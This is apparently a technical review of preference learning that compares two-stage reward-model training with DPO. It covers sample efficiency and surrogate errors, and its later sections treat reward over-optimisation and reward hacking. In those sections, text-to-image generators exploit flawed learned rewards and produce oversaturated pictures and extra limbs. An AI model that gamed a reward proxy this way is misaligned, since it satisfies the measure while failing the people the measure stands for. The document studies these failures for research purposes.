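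$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)\right].$$

For a language model, every quantity in this loss is easy to compute, and training needs no new answers.

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, 80% of annotators prefer A, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A reward model fitted to these choices scores A higher than B by $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$. The second stage then makes A $e^{1.39/0.5}=16$ times as likely as B. DPO fits the odds of A over B so that $\sigma(0.5\log(\text{odds}))=0.8$, which also gives 16 to 1. Both generators give A 94% of the time.

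### When both routes give the same generator

The two routes agree in this example because the reward model and the generator are equally flexible. More generally, suppose the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that have the form $\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ for some setting of the generator, ignoring constants that depend only on the prompt. Fitting the reward model is then the same problem as DPO, and its solution is $\beta\log(p_{\text{DPO}}/p_{\text{ref}})$. The second stage maximises

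$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{DPO}}(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{DPO}}),$$

which is highest when $p_\theta=p_{\text{DPO}}$. The second stage therefore returns the DPO generator.

This result requires both routes to use the same comparisons, Bradley–Terry loss, reference model and $\beta$, and to reach the exact optimum at each stage. It doesn't require a large dataset or a generator that can represent the ideal policy. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a version that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. They also prove a version with the penalty if they also assume that the generator can represent the solution DPO would reach if it could choose from all possible generators.

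The optimum may not exist in practice. If annotators compared each pair only once, a flexible model can keep lowering the loss by pushing each pair's rewards further apart. The result then depends on when training stops, so the two routes can give different results even if their model classes match.

### The argument against a separate reward model

The equivalence suggests a more general argument against using two stages. A reward model contains no information beyond the labels it was trained on, and the second stage adds no human data. Learning a reward model first therefore can't improve on training the generator directly on the labels, and any error in the reward model can only make the result worse.

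By the data processing inequality, nothing computed from a dataset can carry more information about the dataset's source than the dataset itself. Training a separate reward model therefore adds no information about the preferences, but only if the two-stage and direct routes start with the same outside knowledge. A reward model built from a larger pretrained network, or also trained on someone else's comparisons, brings in information that the generator may lack.

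The second stage adds no new information if the reward model scores the generator's new answers, because its scores come from the original comparisons. If people, or a program such as an object detector, score those answers instead, each score can reveal something that the original data did not contain.

Even if both claims are true, the conclusion follows only if DPO also extracts at least as much from the comparisons as the two-stage route does. The data processing inequality limits what any method can learn, but it doesn't rank two particular methods. For instance, the median and the mean of a normal sample are computed from the same data, but the median needs about 57% more observations to estimate the centre equally well. Similarly, DPO may need more comparisons than the two-stage route if the reward is simpler to learn than the policy.

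### Why a reward can be simpler than its policy

A language model writes one token at a time. A reward model can wait for the finished answer, but the generator must choose the first token without knowing what will follow. For a two-word answer $(a,b)$, the value that the optimal generator assigns to the first word is

$$q(a)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{b\sim p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid a)}\big[\exp(r(a,b)/\beta)\big].$$

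Suppose the reward is 1 if the second word is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is 1. The reference model chooses a correct second word 50% of the time after "the" and 10% of the time after "some". The values are then 0.62 and 0.16, so the optimal generator raises the odds of "the" over "some" by a factor of 1.59. The generator has to learn a separate preference for every possible first word, even though the reward doesn't depend on the first word.

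DPO has to learn these preferences from the comparisons, because its reward is a sum of log-probability ratios over the tokens. In the two-stage route, the reward model needs to learn only the rule about the second word. The second stage then finds the consequences for the first word by generating answers and scoring them, which takes more compute but no more human data.

Swamy and colleagues base their main hypothesis on the fact that, on many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one. If neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, the comparisons may be enough to learn a good checker but not a good generator. The second stage then has to consider only generators that are optimal for some simple checker, whereas DPO searches all generators. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO restricted to the same smaller set would give the same result as two stages,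 provided the generator and the simple rewards can represent the solutions. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction except by fitting a simple reward model first.

### Testing the hypothesis on summaries

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations by training Pythia language models to write summaries. The reward model and the generator started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons. In the second stage, the generator wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the generator on the best and the worst, so the one-stage and two-stage methods used the same optimiser.

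Summaries from two-stage training had a higher win rate with GPT-4o as the judge. The difference stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the human comparisons. A second stage also improved a generator already trained with DPO, even though the reward model had learned from the same comparisons.

They then tried to account for the difference in other ways.

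| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages take more training steps | Use the same number of steps for both | Two stages still did better |
| Extra samples make the search easier | Nearly triple the number of prompts in the second stage | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models learn more from varied data | Take all comparisons from one model's answers | A second stage after DPO still helped |
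| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | Test on familiar answers too | Reward models were also better on these |

The last result shows that the advantage is already present on answers like those in the training data, though it doesn't rule out better performance on unfamiliar ones. A model that scored whole summaries predicted held-out human choices better than one that added up token log-probabilities, and including the reference model, as DPO does, reduced accuracy further.

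Some evidence suggests that summaries are easier to check than to write. A reward model much smaller than the generator picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

If two stages help because checking an output is easier than generating one, their advantage should disappear when checking is no easier. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which take little planning to write. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons. A second stage improved the DPO generator's win rate by about one percentage point at most.

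In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. A perfect checker would need the human summary, and a generator that had it could copy it. The second stage did not improve the score. Another pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so the generator had not reached its limit.

Both results match the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have predicted the scores poorly because it wasn't given the human summaries, and a poor reward model would fail to help under almost any hypothesis. Measuring the reward model's accuracy alongside the final score would help separate these explanations. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the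 others.

### When one of the models is too limited

The two routes can differ even with unlimited data. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, then ask what happens if a model can't represent what it needs to learn. They judge each generator by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

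| Reward model can represent the true reward | Generator can represent the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both routes reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | Two stages do at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as two stages, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if the two classes match, otherwise either can win |

Two stages have an advantage when the generator is limited, as a small example shows. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model gives each equally often, and $\beta$ is 1. The generator can only be set to X or Y, and neither is the optimum.

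| | Optimum | Setting X | Setting Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 74% | 74% | 49.5% |
| Answer B | 25% | 20% | 49.5% |
| Answer C | 1% | 6% | 1% |
| Average DPO loss | 0.266 | 0.330 | 0.312 |
| Shortfall in the true objective | 0 | 0.063 | 0.139 |

DPO chooses Y because its loss is lower, although its shortfall is more than twice that of X. Answer C appears in two of the three possible comparisons, so it counts heavily in the loss even though a good generator rarely produces it. With an accurate reward model, the second stage chooses X, because it weights each answer by how often the generator would produce it.

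Conversely, two stages can learn less than one if the reward model is too limited. If the reward model always gave B and C the same score, the second stage would keep them equally likely, as they are in the reference model. A sufficiently flexible generator trained with DPO could learn that B should be 25 times as likely as C.

Shi and colleagues also study online DPO, which collects new preferences on answers from the current generator. In their analysis, these preferences come from the true reward, whereas the second stage in Swamy and colleagues' experiments used labels from a learned reward model. Online DPO can beat both other methods when the reward model and the generator have the same limitations, but it uses new data. If only the generator is limited, online DPO can still do worse than two stages, even when its sampling is designed to bring its loss close to the true objective.

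The researchers used GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters, and took an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They limited the generator by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. Two-stage training beat online DPO when only the generator was limited, and lost when the reward model was limited, whether or not the generator was too. When two-stage training won, its reward model was the true scorer itself, so that result shows the value of a perfect reward model, but not whether a developer could learn one from comparisons.

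Shi and colleagues argue that the generator is usually more limited than the reward model because it has a more complicated function to learn. But reward models are often much smaller than generators. InstructGPT's developers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a generator with 175 billion. A model that size may be able to represent a simple reward, but the difference in size alone doesn't show which model is more limited for its task.

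### How many comparisons each route needs

With limited data, the number of parameters a method must estimate also matters. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods in a simplified setting. They assume finitely many prompts and answers, annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model, and training that reaches the exact optimum. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features, and the generator's log-probabilities are a weighted sum of $d_P$ features, minus a normalising constant.

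Nika and colleagues measure how far the final generator's expected reward falls below the best possible. If both models can represent their targets, the bounds after $n$ comparisons are

$$\text{two stages: } O(\beta K)+\tilde\Theta\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\right),\qquad \text{DPO: } O(\beta K)+\Theta\left(\frac{d_P}{\beta n}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence of the highest-reward generator from the reference model, so the first term is what the penalty adds to the bound. The symbols $O$ and $\Theta$ leave out constant factors, and the tilde means the bound also leaves out logarithmic factors.

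With a million comparisons, 100 reward features, 10,000 generator features and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the estimation term is 0.01 for two stages and 0.1 for DPO, ignoring those factors. At a fixed $\beta$, DPO's term shrinks faster as data accumulates, and the two are equal at 100 million comparisons. If the generator also had only 100 features, DPO's term at a million comparisons would be 0.001, a tenth of the two-stage term. Nika and colleagues instead decrease $\beta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. DPO's estimation term then becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, so the approach whose model has fewer features has the smaller term.

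They also consider a true reward that no weighted sum of the features can match. The two-stage bound then gains an error that more data doesn't remove. DPO's bound gains a different error, which shrinks as $\beta$ falls. But lowering $\beta$ also increases DPO's estimation term, so the developer needs more comparisons to benefit.

Shi and colleagues show that two stages can need less data even when the reward model and the generator have the same number of features. Their task is to write two tokens, $a$ and then $b$, with the reward

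$$r(a,b)=\beta\,w^\top\psi(a)+\beta\,e_1^\top\psi(a,b).$$

The function $\psi$ turns the tokens into $d$ features. The vector $w$ is sparse, with only $k$ of its $d$ entries nonzero, and $e_1$ picks out one feature of the pair. A reward model can use this sparsity to find $w$ from fewer comparisons. DPO must learn the value of the first token, which also depends on the second tokens likely to follow it. In Shi and colleagues' construction, this dependence on the second tokens involves many features, so the generator's parameters are no longer sparse.

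The table gives the rates for the mean squared error in predicted reward differences over the compared pairs. The last column uses $d=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and a million comparisons, and leaves out constant factors.

| Method | Rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, exact search for the relevant features | $k\log d/n$ | 0.00007 |
| Reward model, practical search | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 0.008 |
| DPO | $d/n$ | 0.001 |

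With the exact search, the reward model would need about 69,000 comparisons to reach the error of 0.001 that DPO reaches with a million. But the search may have to consider about $2.6\times10^{23}$ possible sets of ten features. The practical method, which penalises the total size of the weights, has a worse guarantee than DPO in this example.

This isn't specific to these numbers. Shi and colleagues' proof that DPO can't beat the $d/n$ rate applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, which is a million here. The guarantee for the practical method is better than $d/n$ only below about 14,500 comparisons, so the two ranges don't overlap. The theorem therefore proves an advantage for the exact search but not for the practical method, which may still do better than its guarantee.

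The advantage also depends on how sparse the reward is. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features, compared with 1% in the example. At 5%, the exact search would cut the number of comparisons by a factor of about 3 instead of 14. The proof also fixes the weights for the second token at their correct values and doesn't directly extend to answers of three or more tokens.

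Shi and colleagues' experiment with ordinary language-model training is closer to practice. They trained reward models and DPO generators on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once using judgments of which answer was better and once using judgments of which was safer. The separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward when data was scarce. This agrees with the accuracy results of Swamy and colleagues and supports the idea that rewards are easier to learn than generators. However, the experiment did not vary how hard the answers were to check, so it did not repeat the more direct tests with two-word summaries and ROUGE-L.

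### Estimating first or optimising directly

Statisticians face a similar choice when they use data to make a decision with uncertain costs. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three approaches. Estimate-then-optimize fits a probability model by maximum likelihood and then finds the best decision under that model. Integrated estimation-optimization chooses the model's parameters by the cost of the decisions they lead to. Sample average approximation, the simplest of the three, skips the model and chooses the decision with the lowest average cost on the data.

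If the model can represent the true distribution and there is enough data, estimating first does best, the integrated approach comes second and the simplest approach third, although some can tie. This ranking holds for the whole distribution of regret (how much worse the chosen decision is than the best one), not just its average. If the model is wrong, the order reverses, because the simplest approach still reaches the best decision as the data grows without bound, while the other two may not.

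A shop that loses nine times as much from each missing item as from each unsold one should stock the 90th percentile of demand. If demand follows an exponential distribution, the shop can estimate that percentile by estimating the mean and multiplying it by 2.303. The expected extra cost is then about 59% of the extra cost from using the 90th percentile of past sales. The integrated approach has no advantage over using past sales here, because the model has only one parameter and each value corresponds to one stock level.

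Suppose that demand is uniform between 0 and 200 items. The correct stock is 180, and both direct approaches converge to it. The shop that fits an exponential model keeps ordering 230 however much data it collects, even though demand never exceeds 200.

Fitting a reward model before training the generator resembles the estimate-first approach. DPO doesn't correspond closely to the integrated approach, because it chooses parameters by how well they predict preferences, not by the reward the generator receives. Training on measured rewards is closer to the direct approaches in this respect. The ranking by Elmachtoub and colleagues also requires smooth problems, no more model parameters than decision variables, and data that doesn't depend on the decision. A neural generator changes which samples it produces as it trains, so the ranking can't be applied to it directly.

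### Image systems that keep measuring

The results on language models and the general theory all concern data that doesn't grow during training. TDM-R1 and LaSRO measure the target reward of new pictures throughout training, so the claim that the second stage adds no information is false for them. Flow-GRPO and SPM also get new information from such measurements, but without a surrogate, so new information can't explain why a surrogate would do better than direct training. The surrogate would have to make better use of each measurement, perhaps by retaining what it learned from earlier batches or by supplying a gradient.

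Swamy and colleagues note that their theoretical argument also covers reward models learned from pass-or-fail labels, which are similar to an object detector's outputs. Counting giraffes seems easier than drawing them, but the image system already has a detector to check the count and can use its outputs directly.

TDM-R1's surrogate is also more complex than an ordinary reward model, because its reward has the same log-ratio form as DPO's and the surrogate can generate pictures, though less well than the generator it trains. LaSRO's surrogate gives each latent a single score, so the argument about simple checkers fits it better. Neither system's experiments test whether this difference affects how many measurements the surrogate needs.

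The advantage that Shi and colleagues prove for two-stage learning with a limited generator doesn't hold over every method without a surrogate. It arises because DPO weights its errors by how often answers appear in the comparisons. A policy gradient uses the generator's current samples, so it weights rewards by how often the generator produces each picture. If it included every term of the exact gradient and reached the best generator available, it would choose X in the three-answer example, as would a two-stage method with a perfect reward model. With a few-step generator and a detector, however, the policy gradient lacks the term for the last call, which a surrogate can supply.

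## Errors in the surrogate and updating it during training

A surrogate learns from samples collected before the generator starts training on its predictions. That training moves the generator towards samples with high predicted rewards, some of which lie where the surrogate had no data. A small change to the one-number example shows how a surrogate that fits its data well can lead a generator to a nearly worthless result.

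### Following the surrogate past its data

As before, the generator outputs $x=\theta+z$ and starts at $\theta=0$, but the target reward is now 1 only when $x$ lies between 1 and 3. Suppose the developer fitted the surrogate on samples below 2. Of those samples, every one above 1 earned the reward, so the logistic curve with $k=4$ and a threshold of 1 fits them well. With a cutoff of one half, the curve misclassifies only samples above 3, which make up about one in 740 of the initial generator's outputs.

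| Generator's mean $\theta$ | Expected surrogate reward | Expected target reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Both rewards rise until $\theta$ reaches 2. After that the surrogate reward keeps rising while the target reward falls. A generator at $\theta=5$ gets a surrogate reward near 1 but a target reward of about 0.02, compared with 0.68 at $\theta=2$.

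A KL anchor can limit the damage. The KL divergence from the starting generator is $\theta^2/2$, so the developer maximises the surrogate reward minus $\beta\theta^2/2$. With $\beta$ at 1, the maximum is at $\theta = 0.30$, where the target reward is 0.24. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it is at $\theta = 2.13$, where the target reward is 0.68. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it is at $\theta = 3.39$, where the target reward is 0.34. The best $\beta$ depends on where the surrogate goes wrong, which the developer doesn't know in advance. SPM's weak-anchor run lost image quality in a similar way, even though it had no learned reward.

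New labels deal with the cause. If the developer measures 100 samples at $\theta=5$, about 98 of them exceed 3 and earn nothing. A surrogate that can represent both edges, such as

$$\tilde r(x)=\sigma\big(4(x-1)\big)-\sigma\big(4(x-3)\big),$$

can fit the old and new samples together. Its average slope at $\theta=5$ is about −0.07, so the next updates move the generator back, and the slope reaches zero at $\theta=2$. The developer doesn't have to wait until the generator has gone that far. At $\theta=2$, 16% of samples already exceed 3, so a group of 24 would include about four failures that the old surrogate rates highly. LaSRO's refitting works this way, and TDM-R1 also did better with an updated surrogate than with a frozen one.

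### Why a low average error is not enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) give a general version of this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure the surrogate's average error on a data distribution, as a fraction of the target reward's range, and the resulting generator's regret, which is how far its expected reward falls below the best possible, as a fraction of the gap between the best and the worst. A sufficiently small error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions for which some surrogate has that error or less and still produces a generator with high regret.

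The argument is short when the generator simply chooses one picture from a finite set and target rewards run from 0 to 1. Let $x^*$ be the best picture and $\hat x$ the one that the surrogate rates highest. The surrogate can prefer $\hat x$ only if its errors on the two pictures add up to at least the difference in their target rewards. Each error counts towards the average in proportion to the picture's probability under $D$, so

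$$r(x^*)-r(\hat x)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\min_x D(x)}.$$

With 1,000 equally likely pictures, the average error must be at most 0.0001 to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1. A real generator can produce so many pictures that the required error is too small to achieve or even measure. Suppose that one of the 1,000 pictures has a target reward of 0 and the surrogate rates it slightly above 1. The average error is only about 0.001, but a generator that maximises the surrogate always chooses that picture, so its regret is as high as possible.

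Fluri and colleagues also show that the problem can persist when training penalises departures from a reference model. Suppose the reference model produces a particular bad picture once in a million samples. The target reward is 0 for that picture and 1 for every other picture. The surrogate matches the target except on the bad picture, which it gives 2.6, so its average error on the reference model's samples is 2.6 in a million. At $\beta=0.1$, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the odds of the bad picture by $e^{16}$, or about 8.9 million, and so produces it 90% of the time.

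Restricting the surrogate's output to between 0 and 1 would help here. The odds could then rise by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which would keep the bad picture to about 2% of samples. At $\beta=0.01$, the factor could be as large as $e^{100}$, and the restriction would give no useful protection.

### Over-optimisation in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for so many experiments, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and used these as surrogates. As training against a surrogate went on, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and eventually fell.

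With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta_0 d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta_0\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta_0$ differ between the two formulas and change smoothly with the size of the surrogate. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta_0-1}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.9 and $\beta_0$ were 0.3, the peak would come at a KL divergence of 55, and the whole gain would be gone by a divergence of 403. Larger surrogates reached higher peaks. Adding a KL penalty during training did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked much like stopping early.

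Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that models trained with DPO and two related methods got worse as they moved away from the reference model, often before finishing one pass through the data. DPO's loss depends only on the answers that annotators compared. If the probability of a preferred answer falls from 40% to 30% and that of the rejected answer falls from 40% to 3%, the loss improves, even though 47 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that annotators never compared.

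### Reward hacking in image generators

Hong, Kao and colleagues looked for similar failures in image generation in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026). They trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens, separately on HPS, an object detector, and a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They also trained it on HPS and the detector together. All the rewards stayed fixed during training.

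Training on HPS produced bright, oversaturated pictures, and scores on the other measures collapsed soon after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or the prompt-matching judge produced simple scenes with a centered object. Every setting also produced structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the detector made training more stable but did not remove these faults.

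Hong and colleagues then tested the rewards on 202 pairs of pictures, each pair made for the same prompt, with such faults in only one of the two. HPS scored the faultless picture higher 53% of the time, barely above chance. ImageReward did best among the existing rewards, at 68% with ties counted as half. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. The rewards already miss the faults in these test pictures, so they can fail even if training doesn't push the generator toward unusual pictures.

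DeQA, which the earlier comparisons use to detect reward hacking, scored 51% on this test, so a stable DeQA score doesn't show that the pictures are free of extra limbs.

The effect on overall quality depended on the model. The table gives results for the larger Janus-Pro model (7 billion parameters) on WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic |
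|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Object detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Prompt-matching judge | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Training with HPS made the pictures more attractive but less realistic, a clear case of reward hacking. On the 1-billion-parameter model, however, it raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452, and the other rewards raised realism too. A weak generator may have so much room to improve that even a flawed reward makes it better overall.

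Hong and colleagues' proposed remedy is ArtifactReward, in the last row. It uses a vision-language model to check whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, with a prompt that an automatic search tuned on about 200 example images. Adding it raised realism in all five reward settings tested, on both model sizes. It scored 80% on the paired test. ArtifactReward is a fixed second reward aimed at a known fault, so it can't help with a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

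### Refitting the reward without new labels

When new labels are expensive, a developer may want to adapt the surrogate to the current generator using only the original comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) does this by reweighting the comparisons.

The standard pipeline has a limitation that more data can't fix. If the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, its best approximation depends on the samples used to fit it. The pipeline fits the reward model to the starting generator's samples, but a different approximation would be better for the samples the generator produces later. The pipeline can therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

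In the one-number example, a logistic surrogate with a free slope and threshold can't represent the reward, which has two edges. When the curve is fitted to unlimited samples from $\theta=0$, it slopes upwards, because far more samples fall between 1 and 3 than above 3. If it is never refitted, the generator keeps moving up. Refitting it to samples from $\theta=3$ makes it slope downwards, so the generator moves back. Samples from $\theta=2$ give a flat curve, so the generator stays at the best value.

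This happens because the fitted slope has the same sign as the covariance between $x$ and the reward. By the policy-gradient identity, that covariance equals the slope of the expected target reward. Even a surrogate that is too simple for the whole problem can therefore guide the generator well locally, as long as it keeps learning from the current samples.

Importance weighting imitates this refitting with old data. The weight of a comparison is its probability under the current generator divided by its probability under the starting one:

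$$w=\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)\,p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)},\qquad L_{\text{surr}}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big[w\,\ell_\phi(x^w,x^l,c)\big],$$

where $\ell_\phi$ is the Bradley–Terry loss for one pair. The annotator's probability of choosing $x^w$ cancels from the ratio, because it doesn't depend on which model wrote the answers. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on new comparisons from the current generator. The method requires the starting generator to give some probability to everything that the current one can produce, and language models meet this condition because they give every token a probability above zero.

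In practice, that condition is too weak. In the one-number example, the starting generator can produce any number, but it exceeds 5 only once in 3.5 million samples. When single samples from $\theta=0$ are reweighted to represent $\theta=2$, 10,000 of them provide about as much information as 183 samples drawn directly from $\theta=2$. For $\theta=5$, it takes about 72 billion reweighted samples to match one direct sample. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight.

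They therefore greatly weaken the weights in their language-model experiments. Dividing by a mixture of the two generators' probabilities limits each weight to 10, and raising the result to the power 0.001 turns 10 into 1.0023. Small weights stay somewhat further from 1. For example, a pair whose probability has fallen by a factor of $e^{100}$ gets a weight of about 0.90. Refitting the model therefore gives almost every comparison nearly the same weight as before.

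Training alternates between the generator and the reward model. After every 100,000 training samples, the method refits the reward model with the new weights, moves the KL anchor to the latest generator, and resets PPO's value function. An existing 8-billion-parameter reward model stands in for the human annotators. The table shows the win rate against reference answers, as judged by that model, with results after three rounds in the last column.

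| Task and generator | DPO | PPO or GRPO | With reweighted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chat answers, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

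The first row averages three runs, and each other row reports a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4%.

Most of this gain may not come from the weights. In a separate test with one random seed, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL anchor while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The anchor accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points, and refitting the reward model adds the other 4.2. Some of those 4.2 points could come from training a second reward model on the same data rather than from the weights. A run that refits with equal weights would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of refitting.

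Ackermann and colleagues begin with a small demonstration that supports importance weighting more directly. The reward model has only four hidden units, and the importance weights keep their full size, which is practical because the generator outputs just two numbers, compared with dozens of tokens in a summary. Standard training improved the true reward and then made it worse, while refitting the reward model over three rounds came close to the best policy.

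In the language-model experiments, DPO and a weighted version of it did worse with longer training on summaries, so the table reports them after 100,000 samples, while PPO trained on 300,000. With few comparisons, the direct methods did better than the methods with a reward model. This seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues, who found that a separate reward model is more accurate when data is scarce, although higher accuracy may not lead to a higher final win rate.

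### The term that alternation leaves out

Alternating updates treat the generator's samples as fixed data when they train the surrogate. But a change in the surrogate also changes the generator that follows it, and therefore the samples on which the surrogate will have to be accurate. A bilevel formulation includes this effect by placing one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\phi\;L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{x^w,x^l\sim p_{\theta^*(\phi)}}\big[\ell_\phi(x^w,x^l,c)\big],\qquad\theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[\tilde r_\phi\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

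Here the target reward or an annotator decides which sample in each pair is $x^w$. The gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\phi L=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi\ell_\phi\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_\phi\,\nabla_\phi\big(\log p_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x^w\mid c)+\log p_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x^l\mid c)\big)\Big].$$

Ordinary alternation keeps only the first expectation. The second measures how a change in the surrogate would shift the generator towards pairs that are easier or harder to rank. Computing it requires the derivative of the best generator with respect to the surrogate:

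$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}J,$$

where $J$ is the generator's objective. For a generator with a billion parameters, the matrix to invert has $10^{18}$ entries.

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, avoid the inversion by using the same substitution as DPO, which makes the generator and the reward one network. With $F_\theta$ as the log-likelihood of the recorded choice, the gradient to follow uphill becomes

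$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta F_\theta\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[F_\theta\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x^w\mid c)+\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x^l\mid c)\big)\Big].$$

The first part is the ordinary DPO gradient on newly generated pairs, and the second is the missing term. (The paper's simplified formula shows the preferred answer twice, but the line before it implies one term for each answer.) Automatic differentiation can compute this with little extra computation once the answers have been generated.

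The added term makes the generator more likely to write pairs that its implicit reward ranks correctly and confidently. Ding and colleagues interpret this as encouraging varied answers. Suppose the generator writes answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and annotators always prefer A. With an implicit reward difference of 2, a pair of A and B has an $F_\theta$ of −0.13, while a pair of identical answers has −0.69. The added term therefore favours writing B more often to produce mixed pairs, even though A is better. Such exploration can reveal useful comparisons, but too much of it conflicts with the goal of writing good answers.

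SAIL has three versions. DDP uses answers from the dataset and takes some of the preference labels from the generator's own implicit reward. DPP also generates new answers. DPR generates new answers but labels them with a separate, fixed reward model. The table compares each version with DPO on a language model with 500 million parameters, using the best settings from a search.

| Version | New answers | Source of new labels | Gain in win rate, points | Extra training time |
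|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | No | Generator | 3.9 | 12% |
| DPP | Yes | Generator | 11.6 | 86% |
| DPR | Yes | Fixed reward model | 11.4 | 189% |

On Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, DPO had a win rate of 39.1%. DPP raised it to 50.4% and DPR to 47.2%, while DDP lowered it to 36.4%. Training with DPP became unstable and less successful when more than 30% of the data came from the new distribution or the coefficient on the added gradient exceeded 0.4.

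The gains can't be attributed to the missing term alone. DPR comes closest to testing it, because it adds only that term to the DPO gradient, but it also gives the generator new answers and labels that DPO never receives. The natural comparison is iterative DPO on the same new answers, without the added term. The paper's main results compare SAIL only with ordinary DPO and with models before preference training, although its abstract claims an improvement over iterative methods. SAIL also no longer keeps the reward separate from the generator, since the substitution works only when one network is both. A system with a separate surrogate, such as LaSRO or TDM-R1, would still have to estimate how its generator responds to the surrogate.

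### Rewards trained against the generator

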